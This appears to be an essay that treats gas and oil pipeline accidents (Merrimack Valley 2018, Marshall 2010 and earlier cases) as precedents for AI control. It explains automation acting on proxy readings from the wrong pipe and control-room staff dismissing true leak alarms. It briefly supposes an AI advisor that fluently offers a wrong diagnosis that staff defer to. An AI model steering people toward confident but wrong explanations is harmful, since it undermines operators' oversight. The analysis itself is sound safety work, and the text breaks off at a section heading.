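# Pipeline control accidents as precedents for AI control: automation acting on the wrong measurement

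## Pressure control, remote monitoring and proxy measurements

Pipeline control means keeping gas, oil or water at the right pressure and flow inside pipes that nobody can see into. Utilities adjust pressure and flow with valves and pumps and measure them with instruments, whose readings people watch from remote control rooms. Some of the equipment acts on its readings automatically.

Pipeline accidents can happen because a sensor measures the wrong thing or because people misinterpret accurate readings. In September 2018, gas regulators in the Merrimack Valley of Massachusetts worked as designed but let high-pressure gas into a low-pressure network, because their pressure readings came from a main they no longer fed. When an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in July 2010, control-room staff had accurate indications of the rupture but attributed them to a harmless cause for more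 than 17 hours. The automation in both cases was far simpler than anything now called AI, but engineers can use trained software to control valves or to help staff interpret alarms, and that software will depend on the same readings.

### One gas regulator

A regulator is a valve that lowers gas pressure and opens or closes to hold the downstream pressure at a chosen value, called the setpoint. A small pipe called the sensing line (also "control line" or "static line") connects to the downstream main and transmits that main's pressure to the regulator. In a common design, this pressure pushes on one side of a flexible diaphragm while a spring pushes on the other. Such a regulator needs no computer or electricity, and a technician changes the setpoint by tightening or loosening the spring.

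Take a setpoint of 12 inches of water column. The unit is for low gas pressures: one inch equals 0.0361 pounds per square inch, so 12 inches is a little over 0.4 pounds. At dinner time households light their stoves and the pressure in the main slips to 11.5 inches. The lower pressure reaches the diaphragm through the sensing line, the spring pushes the valve further open, more gas enters, and the main climbs back towards 12. When the stoves go off, the pressure rises past 12 and the valve moves towards closed. The whole rule fits on one line:

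error = setpoint − sensed pressure

A positive error opens the valve and a negative error closes it. This is a feedback loop, because each valve movement changes the pressure, which then determines the next movement.

The rule works only if opening the valve raises the sensed pressure, a condition that the formula does not show. If the sensing line ends in a pipe that the valve does not feed, opening the valve does not reduce the error, and falling pressure in that pipe will drive the valve fully open and hold it there. A reading that is wrongly high closes the valve and cuts customers' gas supply, while one that is wrongly low opens the valve and connects customers to the supply side. The stations in the Merrimack Valley took in gas at about 75 pounds per square inch and delivered it at 12 inches of water column, according to *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions,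 and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates pipeline accidents. The inlet pressure was therefore roughly 170 times the outlet pressure.

With that much pressure behind one valve, utilities install two regulators in series. The worker regulator controls the pressure, and the monitor regulator takes over if the worker fails. Each of the 14 stations in the Merrimack Valley had such a pair, and each regulator had its own sensing line. In Burlington, Iowa, in 1969, a bulldozer struck a regulator station and damaged the worker. The monitor took over and limited the pressure, but not to the intended 0.25 pounds per square inch. The gas company estimated that the pressure reached 1.25 pounds, compared with 55 on the inlet side. Fire still destroyed six homes.

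A US rule requires a design in which no single incident, such as an explosion in the vault or a vehicle strike, can affect both the regulator and its overpressure protection. Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for an event that disables both a control function and its backup. The rule's examples are of physical damage, and the station at the centre of the Merrimack Valley accident complied with the rule.

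### Low-pressure and high-pressure distribution

A gas distribution system carries gas through underground mains, then through a smaller service line to each customer's meter. In a low-pressure system, the gas in the main is at about the pressure that stoves and boilers use, so houses have no regulator. A pressure increase in the main therefore reaches every burner and pilot light on the network. In earlier accidents that the NTSB reviewed, oversized pilot flames set fire to nearby objects. In Centralia, Missouri, in 1982, some pilot lights blew out instead, and gas escaped indoors.

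A high-pressure system runs its mains well above the pressure appliances can take, so every meter has a regulator, and a further device protects the house if that regulator fails. Each service line also has an excess flow valve, which restricts the gas if the line breaks between the street and the meter. A pressure surge in the main is therefore very unlikely to reach many customers at once.

Customers on low-pressure systems are therefore more exposed than those on high-pressure ones. Federal rules require a regulator or protective device at each house on a high-pressure system but not on a low-pressure one, where all the protection is at the regulator stations. The NTSB called this an inherent weakness of low-pressure distribution. NiSource, the parent company of the Merrimack Valley utility, operated 732 low-pressure systems. If automation at a single station acts on a bad reading, the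 error can affect every household on the network because there is no second valve between the station and the houses.

### What a control room sees

Pressure regulators act on site, while people monitor the pipeline remotely through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that brings readings and alarms to a control room. The *Fact Sheet* on remote control centres from the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the US agency that writes pipeline safety rules, describes how this works. Field instruments measure pressure, flow, temperature, density and tank level. A remote terminal unit at the site collects these values, digitises them and transmits them by telephone line or satellite, typically every 5 or 15 seconds or whenever a value changes. The SCADA computer records the data, draws a schematic of the pipeline with the state of each pump and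 valve, plots trends and raises alarms. Some systems also send commands back along the same route to start a pump or close a valve.

Not every SCADA system can send commands to pipeline equipment. The federal definition, as given in Butler's PHMSA presentation *Control Rooms & Controllers May Not Be Just What You Think*, covers a computer system that collects and displays pipeline information and "may have the ability to send commands back". Under the US control-room rule, as described in the Federal Register notice *Pipeline Safety* (2009), the person at the console may operate equipment directly or alert others to act. (US documents call this person a "controller". Here "control-room operator" means the person, and "controller" means a device or an algorithm.) The SCADA system for the Merrimack Valley could only monitor, so the control-room operator in Columbus, Ohio, could respond to a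 high-pressure alarm only by telephoning a technician.

Operators can have good data on screen and still respond slowly. The NTSB's *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines* (2005) reviewed the 13 accidents on oil and other hazardous-liquid pipelines that the agency had investigated between April 1992 and October 2004. In ten of them, some aspect of the SCADA system had made the accident more severe, and the main problem was delay between recognising a leak and starting to limit it. The NTSB chose which accidents to investigate, so this proportion is not an estimate of how often control rooms fail, but the findings suggest examining the SCADA system and response delays when they do.

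### How software infers a leak

SCADA displays pressures and flows but doesn't directly show whether oil is escaping. To detect leaks, companies that run liquid pipelines often use a leak-detection model, software that compares measured flow and pressure with what an intact pipe should produce. The American Petroleum Institute's *Computational Pipeline Monitoring for Liquid Pipelines* (2002), an industry standard since superseded, describes several methods. The simplest is line balance, which a person can do by hand. It subtracts the volume that leaves the pipe from the volume that enters it over a chosen period, and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold.

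Line balance goes wrong whenever the pipe itself stores or gives up oil. Oil compresses slightly under pressure and expands with heat, so a line coming up to pressure takes in more than it delivers although nothing is leaking. Volume balance corrects for this:

imbalance = volume in − volume out − change in the volume held in the pipe

Nobody can measure the last term directly, so the software estimates it from pressures and temperatures at a few points. A real-time transient model simulates the hydraulics of the whole line, accounting for its diameters, lengths, valves and elevations, and compares the simulated pressures and flows with the measured ones as conditions change.

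Enbridge, the Canadian company whose line ruptured near Marshall, used a model of this last type. According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release, Marshall, Michigan* (2012), the software used live pressure, flow, temperature and density data to calculate the expected flow in each section between meters. It could raise alarms for periods of 5 minutes, 20 minutes or 2 hours. An alarm for a shorter period indicated a larger apparent leak, because a smaller loss has to accumulate for longer before it stands out from the noise.

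*Leak Detection Study* (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012), a review for PHMSA, found that the smallest leak such a model can detect depends on meter error and on uncertainty about how much the pipe holds, both of which grow with the flow rate. Enbridge's line carried about 11.9 million gallons a day in 2010. If the combined uncertainty were 1 percent of that flow (a round number, for illustration), a leak of about 80 gallons a minute could go undetected.

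The models also assume a pipe full of liquid, and their calculations mean little when it isn't. Where the pressure drops low enough for the oil to vaporise, often at a high spot on the route, a vapour pocket forms. Pipeline staff call this column separation or slack line. When pumping resumes, the incoming oil fills the pocket before it reaches the far end, so the meters show more going in than coming out, much as they would with a leak. A rupture that drains the pipe also leaves a void, so a real leak can be mistaken for column separation. The American Petroleum Institute acknowledged in its standard that most methods had not proved satisfactory in slack-line conditions, and described the software as an aid that was not meant to replace human judgement about shutting a line down.

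Shaw and colleagues pointed out that most leak-detection technologies infer a leak from a secondary effect, such as an abnormal pressure or an imbalance, which can often have other causes. They objected to the habit of treating every alarm without a leak as a software failure. In their account, an alarm starts a sequence of detection, confirmation and shutdown, and how long a company should allow for it depends on how reliable the first detection is and how bad a release would be.

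### Proxy measurements and three kinds of fault

A proxy measurement is a reading used in place of a quantity that nobody measures. Examples are an imbalance used to indicate a leak, and the pressure at the end of a sensing line used to represent the pressure across a whole neighbourhood. Utilities need proxies because they cannot put an instrument everywhere. Each proxy relies on a physical link. An imbalance is a reliable sign of a leak only if the oil pipe is full, and the sensing line represents the neighbourhood only if its tap connects to the mains that customers use. An instrument that measures only the proxy gives no warning when the link breaks.

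A valid measurement must be accurate and must come from the thing it is supposed to represent. A measurement can fail either requirement, and people can still make mistakes with one that meets both.

The familiar fault is an inaccurate instrument, such as a pressure transmitter that has drifted and shows 10 inches when the main is at 12. Comparing it with a reference gauge or a second, independent instrument on the same pipe will reveal the error.

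An accurate instrument attached to the wrong thing is harder to catch than an inaccurate one, because it passes calibration. A second instrument on the same pipe will give the same reading and falsely reassure people. The Merrimack Valley pressure regulators had this fault. Enbridge had a harmless version at one pump station, where the pressure transmitters sat behind valves that the company had shut for an inspection. They were measuring a closed-off section of pipe, and an analyst had to override their readings manually in the leak-detection model.

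The remaining fault lies with the people who interpret a valid measurement. An alarm sounds and they settle on an innocent explanation, as Enbridge's staff did when they attributed the signs of the rupture to column separation. A way to test that explanation might have helped, whereas better instruments would have given them more valid readings to explain away.

### Learned controllers and AI advisors

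A utility can use trained software at the two places where these accidents happened. A learned controller is a control policy, trained from data or simulation, that sets valves, pumps or setpoints. A water company might train one on a simulated network to choose pump speeds every few minutes from tank levels and expected demand. Such a controller does the same job as the gas regulator, but it uses many inputs instead of one, and training rather than a spring determines how it responds.

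An AI advisor interprets readings or recommends actions to a person who remains in command. When a leak alarm sounds on an oil line, it might compare the alarm with the last hour of pressures and advise the control-room operator that a rupture is more likely than column separation. The operator decides whether to shut down the line. The industry wanted something like this well before current AI. The American Petroleum Institute listed automatic evaluation of an alarm's cause as a desirable feature in the 2007 edition of its standard, which the NTSB quotes, and mentioned expert systems as one way to provide it.

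A gas regulator and an AI advisor differ in authority, meaning the range, speed and duration of the actions each can take without anyone's consent. The regulator has complete authority over one valve and can use it within minutes. The advisor has no formal authority, but a person who always follows its advice gives it a good deal in practice.

The accidents involved a mechanical valve with a fixed rule and control room staff with procedures. A learned controller would depend on its readings as completely as the valve did, but it might have enough other inputs to detect that one of them no longer made sense, or it might respond to the bad reading in a way nobody predicted. An AI advisor at Marshall might have challenged the column-separation explanation, or might have offered it sooner and more fluently. It is therefore an open question how much we can learn about trained systems from accidents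 with simple automation and human interpreters, and at what point the comparison stops being useful.

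## Regulators that controlled the pressure in the wrong main

Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a NiSource subsidiary, ran the low-pressure network in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover. Its oldest mains were cast iron from the early 1900s. In 2016 the company began replacing one of them, under South Union Street in Lawrence, with a plastic main. Contractors had laid the new pipe by the end of that year, and the company connected it to the network. City paving restrictions then delayed the remaining work for more than a year.

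During the delay, gas from the Winthrop Avenue regulator station flowed into both mains. The station's sensing lines still ran to the cast-iron main, but the two mains were connected, so the pressure in one was a good proxy for the pressure in the other until the afternoon of 13 September 2018.

### The work at Salem Street

A Columbia Gas construction coordinator and four employees of the contractor Feeney Brothers worked that day at the corner of South Union and Salem Streets, about half a mile north of the station. Their job was to finish connecting the plastic main and abandon the cast-iron one. A 2-inch bypass pipe still linked the two. Shortly before 4 p.m. the crew closed the valves at either end of the bypass and cut it, as the work plan instructed. The company had used similar instructions for 12 earlier connections on the project, but none had taken the cast-iron main out of service.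 The crew later told a manager that they had confirmed normal pressure across the whole network before removing the bypass.

With no supply, the cast-iron main began to lose pressure. According to the NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review (Urgent)* (2018), a set of recommendations issued two months after the accident, the regulators opened further once the pressure had dropped by about 0.25 inches of water column, sending more gas into the plastic main. None of that gas could reach the cast-iron main, so the sensed pressure kept falling and the valves kept opening until they no longer restricted the flow from a 75-pound supply into a system meant for 12 inches of water column. The monitor regulator opened along with the worker regulator because its sensing line ran to the same abandoned main.

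Within minutes the crew saw the gauge on the plastic main climb past the expected reading. A fitting blew off the pipe into a worker's hand. While the crew were plugging the leak, they heard emergency vehicles and saw smoke in several directions. The station kept feeding the network until a technician shut it down at about 4:30 p.m.

An 18-year-old man died when a house exploded and its chimney fell on the car he was sitting in. Another 22 people, including three firefighters, went to hospital. The fires and explosions damaged 131 structures, including at least five destroyed homes. Most of the damage came from fires started by gas appliances. Officials asked more than 50,000 residents to leave. Columbia Gas cut off 10,894 customers, some as a precaution, and took three months to restore service to most of them. About 2,300 families moved into hotels, apartments or trailers in the meantime.

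### A toy model of the fault

A toy model with invented numbers shows why the valves opened all the way. Let P be the true pressure in the mains that supply customers and S the sensed pressure, both in inches of water column. Let u be the valve opening, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open).

u = clip(u0 + K(12 − S), 0, 1)

C dP/dt = Qmax·u − D·√(P/12)

The first line describes the regulator. At the setpoint of 12 inches the valve sits at u0, and it moves by K for every inch of error. "Clip" keeps the valve position between 0 and 1. The second line describes the gas balance in the mains. Pressure rises when more gas enters than leaves, and C is how much gas the mains absorb for each inch of rise. Qmax is the flow through a fully open valve. The model treats it as constant because the supply pressure is so far above the downstream pressure that downstream changes hardly affect the flow. D is the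 flow customers use at 12 inches. The square root is there because flow through a fixed opening, such as a burner, rises roughly with the square root of the pressure.

Suppose a fully open valve can pass 2.4 times normal demand, so Qmax = 2.4D. The valve then holds the pressure at 12 inches with an opening of 1/2.4, or about 0.42. Let K be 0.5 per inch.

In normal operation the sensing line is connected to the right main and S equals P. If demand rises by 20 percent, the pressure falls slightly, the valve opens to about 0.50, and the main settles at 11.84 inches. If the valve stayed at its old opening, the pressure would fall to 8.3 inches, so feedback reduces the error from nearly 4 inches to less than a fifth of an inch.

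Now separate the mains, so that S decays towards zero whatever the valve does. For any given opening, the true pressure settles where inflow equals outflow:

P = 12 × (2.4u)²

| Sensed pressure (inches) | Valve opening | True pressure settles at (inches) | Same, in pounds per square inch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.42 | 12 | 0.4 |
| 11.75 | 0.54 | 20 | 0.7 |
| 11.5 | 0.67 | 31 | 1.1 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 58 | 2.1 |
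| 10.8 or less | 1 | 69 | 2.5 |

If the sensed pressure stopped a quarter of an inch below the setpoint, the true pressure would still climb to 20 inches, because the extra gas never reaches the sensing line to correct the error. The valve is fully open by the time the abandoned main has lost a tenth of its pressure, so the rest of the fall to zero has no further effect. A gauge on the old main at that moment would have shown almost 11 inches, which looks like a slightly heavy load.

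C affects only how fast the pressure rises. K determines how small a pressure drop opens the valve fully, so the accident would have started sooner with a more sensitive regulator. The final pressure depends only on how much gas the open valve can pass compared with demand. If the valve can pass twice the normal demand, the pressure in the model settles at 48 inches, and if it can pass three times the normal demand, the pressure settles at 108 inches.

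A Columbia Gas manager and a pipefitter measured 2.5 pounds per square inch at a house near the work site at 5:19 p.m. The model gives the same figure only because its ratio of 2.4 was chosen to produce it, so the match is not evidence that the model is right. The pressure had probably been higher earlier, because the technician had isolated the Winthrop Avenue station about 50 minutes before the measurement and gas was still escaping. The NTSB did not give a peak pressure for the network.

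The model also has one station, while the network had 14. The others presumably sensed the true pressure and closed as it rose, but a closed regulator cannot remove gas that another station has let in. The basic settings are less certain than the round numbers suggest, though the differences don't change the mechanism. The *Incident Report* (2022) by the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities, the state agency that oversees gas companies, gives an inlet pressure of about 90 pounds and setpoints of 11 inches for the worker and 14 for the monitor.

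### How the company lost track of the sensing lines

Columbia Gas should have moved the sensing lines to the plastic main before abandoning the old one. Some of its staff knew this, but nobody wrote it into the plans. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was weak engineering management, which did not adequately plan, review, sequence and oversee the work.

NiSource's records of the sensing lines were scattered. The company listed ten kinds of record on its regulator stations, six of which included sensing lines. Four of the six were at the operations centre in Lawrence, one was an electronic archive, and one was a set of books that technicians carried in their vehicles. The field engineer who planned the job relied largely on the company's digital mapping system and also had schematic drawings of the stations, but neither showed sensing lines.

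The Measurement and Regulation department, which maintained the regulators, knew the most about the lines, but one of its supervisors told investigators that only the newest stations had drawings of them. He said the department often couldn't help colleagues mark the lines "because we don't know where they are". He called the old record books "our bibles". Staff weren't supposed to keep them, but he had sometimes found them more current than the new drawings. NiSource maintained that its employees knew how to find the information. The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities later found that the company had missed an August 2011 federal deadline for a plan to gather knowledge of its regulator stations.

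An e-mail from October 2016 is the clearest sign that people understood the static lines had to be moved. The construction leader in Lawrence wrote to the measurement department that his crews were working near the station and would be "eventually moving the static lines to the new outlet piping". No work order followed, and the recipient had left the company by the time of the accident. In an affidavit signed 231 days after the accident, a contract inspector said that he and the construction leader had discussed the need to move the lines and agreed to return to it later. The construction leader signed the project's reviews before and after sending his e-mail without objecting that this step was missing.

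Those "constructability reviews", in which departments check a plan for errors and omissions before work starts, were the company's formal safeguard. The form required signatures from engineering and construction, but the measurement department's signature was optional, and the project engineer decided whether to involve it. The measurement department did not sign the South Union Street forms. Managers higher up approved the project without going through the work package step by step, and one director said he did not look closely at routine jobs.

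Accounts of what the field engineer knew are hard to reconcile. The NTSB reported in 2018 that he had planned the work without consulting drawings of the sensing lines and had limited knowledge of what would happen if the regulators lost them. Yet his training had covered the subject, and he said in an affidavit that he had raised it with the measurement department and came away believing that engineering needed to do nothing more. NiSource did not require staff to record such conversations, so nobody can now establish what the department told him.

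The training had included a company notice that described this failure. In 2014, a NiSource crew digging to repair a leak in Frankfort, Kentucky, uncovered a sensing line and nearly hit it. The crew did not know what the small pipe was for. NiSource responded in 2015 with an operational notice warning that a broken line would cause the regulator to open and might lead to a catastrophe. According to the notice, the same would happen if the flow through the line stopped for another reason, such as a "control line isolated from the regulator it is controlling".

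The precautions in the notice were much narrower than the warning. Crews had to consult the measurement department before digging within 25 feet of a regulator station, a distance meant to cover the station's buried equipment. The work at Salem Street was more than 2,000 feet away. A 25-foot limit is suited to preventing a digger from hitting a small pipe, but the reading also depended on every section of main and every valve between the end of the sensing line and the customers. A crew could break that connection from half a mile away without touching the sensing line.

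Columbia Gas may once have had a broader precaution, requiring a technician to watch a pressure gauge whenever a crew depressurised a main. The NTSB reported in 2018 that this requirement had been in place until about four years earlier. NiSource denied that such a policy had ever existed and supplied sworn statements from 18 employees. In its final report, the NTSB said it had found no documents showing the policy, though a current and a former employee remembered technicians helping in this way.

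NiSource blamed the city's suspension of the work, which had led to an almost complete change of project staff. The 2016 team had not passed on what it knew about the sensing lines. The NTSB rejected the delay as a cause, because the work order had lacked the step from the beginning and would have produced the same accident two years earlier. That is true if the crew had followed the order exactly, but the people who wrote and received the 2016 e-mail might have stepped in. Still, a safeguard that depends on the same people being there is weak. NiSource later showed that proper records were feasible by locating and mapping the sensing lines at all 2,072 of its low-pressure regulator runs by May 2019.

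### El Paso, Centralia and other precedents

Southern Union Gas had the same accident in El Paso, Texas, on 9 August 1977. A crew was replacing part of a cast-iron main that operated at 6 ounces per square inch, or about 10 inches of water column. They closed two valves about 70 feet apart, then inserted a plug to separate the section from the nearby regulator station. A 2-inch bypass kept gas flowing to customers. The isolated section contained the sensing lines of both the regulator and its monitor. When the pressure there fell to zero, the regulator and monitor both opened and let gas from a 20-pound supply into the network.

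The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) P-77-43* reports that high pressure reached more than 750 customer service lines across seven blocks. Pilot lights and burners flared and set fire to nearby materials. The surge lasted an estimated 4 to 7 minutes, until the crew heard gas rushing through the station and reopened the plug, which would have reconnected the sensing lines to the live main. The nearest recording gauge was seven blocks away, and its pen ran off the chart at 12 ounces, twice the normal pressure. A few people had minor injuries.

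El Paso helps show how much records mattered in Lawrence. Southern Union Gas knew that the section contained the sensing lines, but apparently did not recognise that isolating it would disable both regulators. A complete map of the lines would therefore not have been enough unless someone also considered what the regulators would do once the pipe they were sensing was isolated. The agency recommended that the company evaluate the effects on the whole system before taking any part out of service, advice that would have applied equally to South Union Street 41 years later.

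The Lawrence accident probably did much more harm than the El Paso one because the crew was farther from the station and the gas flowed for longer. The El Paso crew worked close enough to hear the station and could undo the isolation by opening one fitting. The Lawrence crew had cut the link and could not see the station, which kept feeding gas for about half an hour.

In January 1982, in Centralia, Missouri, a city backhoe clearing a ditch beside a regulator station snagged and severed the regulator's sensing line, a three-quarter-inch steel pipe. The regulator could no longer sense the pressure in the system, so it opened. Gas at 47 pounds per square inch entered a network that normally ran at 11 inches of water column, or about 0.4 pounds per square inch. Of the 167 buildings affected, 12 were destroyed and 32 had moderate to heavy damage. Five people had minor injuries.

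Centralia had a protection that did not depend on the severed line, a relief valve that should have vented the excess gas outdoors. The NTSB concluded in *Safety Recommendation(s) P-82-32 through -36* (1982) that an operational relief valve would have prevented the accident. According to a related NTSB letter, someone had turned the valve off at an inspection in September 1981. It opened properly when investigators tested it after the accident. For five years, the company had filed its annual inspection reports without any manager reviewing them. The serviceman who carried out the last inspection said he had told his supervisor about the valve, but no record shows what the supervisor did. As in Lawrence, the company had the information but never used it to make a decision.

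In East Boston in 1983, water from a broken main flooded a regulator vault, leaked into the space above a regulator's diaphragm and held the valve open. The pressure in the network more than doubled. In other accidents on the NTSB's list, high-pressure gas got in another way. In Mansfield, Ohio, for example, a crew mistook a low-pressure main for a high-pressure one and connected it to a high-pressure main. Of the accidents in the seven earlier investigations, only El Paso had the same mechanism as the Merrimack Valley. The list cannot show how often crews isolate a sensing line and notice in time to prevent an accident.

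### Whether the regulators worked

Tests after the accident showed no deficiencies in the Winthrop Avenue regulators, and the NTSB ruled out their condition as a factor. The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities agreed that the station had functioned as designed. It described the signal the station acted on as a "false" reading of no pressure, but the reading was accurate for the cast-iron main, where the pressure was falling.

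The claim that the regulators worked rules out some remedies. A new regulator of the same type would have opened too, as would one with a better-calibrated diaphragm. The claim also led investigators to examine the project's planning, where they found the omission.

But the claim is of little use for judging the whole system, because the specification that the regulators met concerned only the sensed pressure. The station's purpose was to keep gas at a safe pressure in people's kitchens, and controlling the sensed pressure does that only if the sensing line ends in a main that the valve feeds. The designers had built that assumption into the station decades earlier, and Columbia Gas gave nobody the job of checking it when construction changed the pipes.

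The industry code, like the federal rule, deals with physical damage. It requires companies to protect sensing lines from falling objects, digging and other foreseeable harm, but nothing had damaged the lines at Winthrop Avenue.

The NTSB found that the station complied with the rules, but the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities found a violation of the rule that pressure-control devices must be designed to prevent accidental overpressure, which it had already cited against the same company over a 2016 incident in Taunton. Columbia Gas settled that and other enforcement matters by consent order for $12 million. The agencies seem to have disagreed because they compared different things with the rule. The NTSB looked at the equipment, a redundant pair of the kind the rule describes, while the state agency gave weight to the pair's failure to prevent the overpressure.

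The federal interpretation is more worrying for anyone who certifies automation, because it means a station can satisfy the rules and still depend on a connection that no test examines. An acceptance test that supplies readings to a controller and checks its response can pass even when the sensor is on the wrong pipe, whether the controller is a spring or a trained policy.

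## Control rooms that explained away true readings

The pressure regulators in Lawrence acted on readings from the wrong pipe. In the oil spills at Marshall in 2010, San Pedro Bay, California, in 2021 and Main Pass in the Gulf of Mexico in 2023, control-room staff had readings from the right pipe that pointed to a leak but decided the pipe was probably intact.

### Marshall: alarms during a planned shutdown

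Enbridge ran Line 6B, a 30-inch pipe between Griffith, Indiana, and Sarnia, Ontario, from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. On 25 July 2010 the company planned to stop the line for ten hours because of a delivery schedule. The operator on duty had 29 years of experience but was requalifying after six months' leave, and a colleague with 30 years' experience was mentoring him from the next console. At 5:55 p.m. Michigan time he began switching off pumps, starting at the upstream end. At 5:57 he raised the holding pressure at the Stockbridge pump station. About 45 seconds later the pipe split just downstream of Marshall, the station before Stockbridge.

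Three alarms appeared on his screen almost at once: an invalid pressure at Marshall, a low pressure on the inlet side of its pumps, and an automatic shutdown of the station. Within the same few seconds he sent Marshall a stop command, as planned, so the station ended up in the state he expected. The two pressure alarms cleared within five seconds and then came back.

By 6:03 p.m. the leak-detection model had raised a 5-minute alarm, the kind that indicates the largest leaks. The alarm cleared about three minutes later because the oil had stopped flowing, so the model had no imbalance to detect. The supervisor of the leak-detection group told the NTSB that staff commonly understood that these alarms clear after a shutdown, but this was not in any procedure. The operator and his mentor said they were no longer concerned about the low pressure at Marshall once the alarm cleared. The pressure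 there stayed at zero all night, while a 75-mile section of line between closed valves drained through the break.

The night shift took over between 8:00 and 8:30 p.m. Enbridge required staff to pass on certain information at handover but did not require them to write it down. The incoming operator, who had three and a half years' experience, later said that nobody had told him about the alarms.

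He started the line at 4:04 a.m. and had a 5-minute leak alarm by 4:12. At 4:24, after further alarms, the pressure just past Marshall was still below 1 pound per square inch, so he started a larger pump. At about 5:00 he told the shift lead, who supervised the room, that oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour. The terminal at Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since startup, an amount the pumps were now supplying every 11 minutes. The shift lead told him to stop.

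At 7:20 a.m. he tried again, with approval from an on-call supervisor. Leak alarms returned within 16 minutes, and he shut the line down at 7:52. The pressure downstream of Marshall stayed at or below 4 pounds per square inch in both runs, compared with a peak of 486 before the rupture. The two runs lasted about an hour and a half in total and put 683,436 gallons into a broken pipe, 81 percent of the spill.

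### Why staff believed in column separation

Enbridge employed analysts to interpret alarms from the leak-detection model. The analysts were outside the chain of command, and the control-room operator had the final authority to stop the line. In practice, operators treated an analyst's interpretation as conclusive and did not always look further, according to the NTSB's *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA)* (2012), a factual report from the same investigation.

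The analyst on the first evening had been in the job for 18 months and had never operated a pipeline. Within minutes of the alarm, he attributed it to column separation. The operator agreed, saying it would probably last until the restart at 4:00 a.m., and nobody investigated what had caused the separation. The night analyst, a former operator with 20 years' experience, reached the same conclusion, so inexperience with pipelines cannot fully explain the mistake.

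Column separation was a reasonable first guess. The night analyst told investigators that it accounted for three of every five calls he received in a typical shift. Leak alarms often appeared without a leak when staff started or stopped a line, and few of the operators or shift leads had ever seen a rupture. They practised leaks once a year on a simulator, but it did not include alarms from the leak-detection model, so their training never showed them the alarm and a leak together.

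The model also had a real fault that night. It was still using readings from transmitters at the Niles pump station that an inspection had cut off from the flowing oil, so it overstated the column separation until the night analyst overrode them. With the station closed, its pumps could not help raise the pressure farther along the line, which gave the operator another reason to expect a slow start. A valve downstream had also lost communication with the control room.

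The explanation was circular. Enbridge's flowchart for analysts treated the model as unreliable whenever it detected vapour, but the model also registers the void left by a rupture as column separation. So a rupture could both trigger a leak alarm and produce the evidence that staff used to dismiss it. Once staff accepted column separation as the cause, further alarms looked like more symptoms of it.

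The analyst's use of the word "false" made matters worse. Under the flowchart, an analyst who found vapour was to report that the software was unreliable and leave the decision about starting the line to the operator. The control room's own procedures led staff to expect a verdict of "valid" or "false", terms the flowchart did not use. At 6:35 a.m. the shift lead telephoned the on-call supervisor and added the night analyst to the call. The analyst described the alarm as false because the model was unreliable with column separation present. An unreliable alarm is no evidence that a pipe is sound, but the supervisor answered, "To me it sounds like you need to try again and monitor it."

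Staff also needed approval from a supervisor or regional manager to restart after an alarm classified as valid, but not after one classified as false. The NTSB described the analyst as the de facto team leader during these events, because he had supplied a cause and a remedy as well as a judgement on the alarm. An AI advisor could end up in much the same position.

### The evidence against column separation

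A vapour pocket has a limited volume, so continued pumping should fill it and restore the pressure. The shift lead used this fact during the first restart to estimate that the line would need about 20 minutes to fill. His estimate was in effect a test of the vapour-pocket explanation, and the pressure did not recover in that time. But nobody had decided beforehand what to conclude from such a result. On the 6:35 call the analyst said that the separation was severe and that the oil was filling the line instead of flowing through it.

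The volumes made column separation increasingly hard to believe. A mile of pipe with Line 6B's dimensions holds about 187,000 gallons, so the oil pumped in during the two restarts would have filled more than three and a half miles of empty pipe. The terrain did not favour it either, since the ground between Marshall and the next station rose by no more than 100 feet. Column separation may have been common across Enbridge's network, but the company's alarm records listed only three leak alarms caused by it on Line 6B in the previous year, all with the vapour indicated at a terminal much further downstream.

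The zero pressure at Marshall was even stronger evidence because it came straight from the pipe, so a fault in the leak-detection model could not explain it. Column separation could also produce low pressure, but it became a poor explanation once the pumps had run for an hour and the pressure had barely changed.

The night analyst finished overriding the bad readings from Niles at about the time the first restart ended. The alarms came back during the second restart, so those readings had not been their main cause.

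Enbridge's procedures would have settled the question without any of this reasoning. They listed sudden pressure drops, a station shutdown with a drop in pressure, and an active leak alarm as leak triggers. Three triggers together required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to field staff, and the first evening had produced all three. Under another procedure, operators had to treat a difference of more than 10 percent between the volumes entering and leaving the line as a confirmed leak. At least one procedure could have misled the operator, though. If pressure changes failed to travel along a line during startup, he had to check whether the line had held enough pressure while shut down. If it had not, he was to follow the instructions for column separation. A pipe that had burst during the shutdown would probably have failed that check, leading him to diagnose column separation instead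 of a leak.

Some of the staff considered a leak. During the first restart, the line's operator told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking. One of the two." The terminal operator told investigators that he had raised the possibility with both shift leads and the analyst, who dismissed it. After the second restart, the line's operator told him, "Something about this feels wrong." The line's operator could stop the line at any time, and did so twice, but he left the diagnosis to people with more standing who had already settled on column separation.

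### The telephone call that ended it

The operator on the next day shift reviewed the SCADA history, found the sudden pressure drop at Marshall from the previous evening and told his shift lead. At 10:16 a.m. the other shift lead asked Enbridge's regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager didn't think so. He said that if the pipe had ruptured, someone would have noticed it or smelled it, and "We haven't had any phone calls." He was comfortable with the control room starting the line a third time.

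People near Marshall had been calling 911 since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters had searched the area with combustible gas detectors and found nothing. Seven more calls came in over the next 14 hours, and the dispatchers told callers that the fire department had already investigated. Neither the firefighters nor the dispatchers contacted Enbridge. The manager took the lack of calls to the company as evidence that the pipe was intact, but it could have been evidence only if residents and firefighters knew whose pipeline it was and how to report a leak. In a 2009 survey of people near pipelines, only 23 percent of the public respondents said they were very well informed about the pipelines in their community.

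At 11:17 a.m. a worker from another utility, Consumers Energy, called the control room to report oil entering a creek. Staff then recognised the rupture, more than 17 hours after it happened, and closed remote valves on either side of it at 11:18.

### The 10-minute rule

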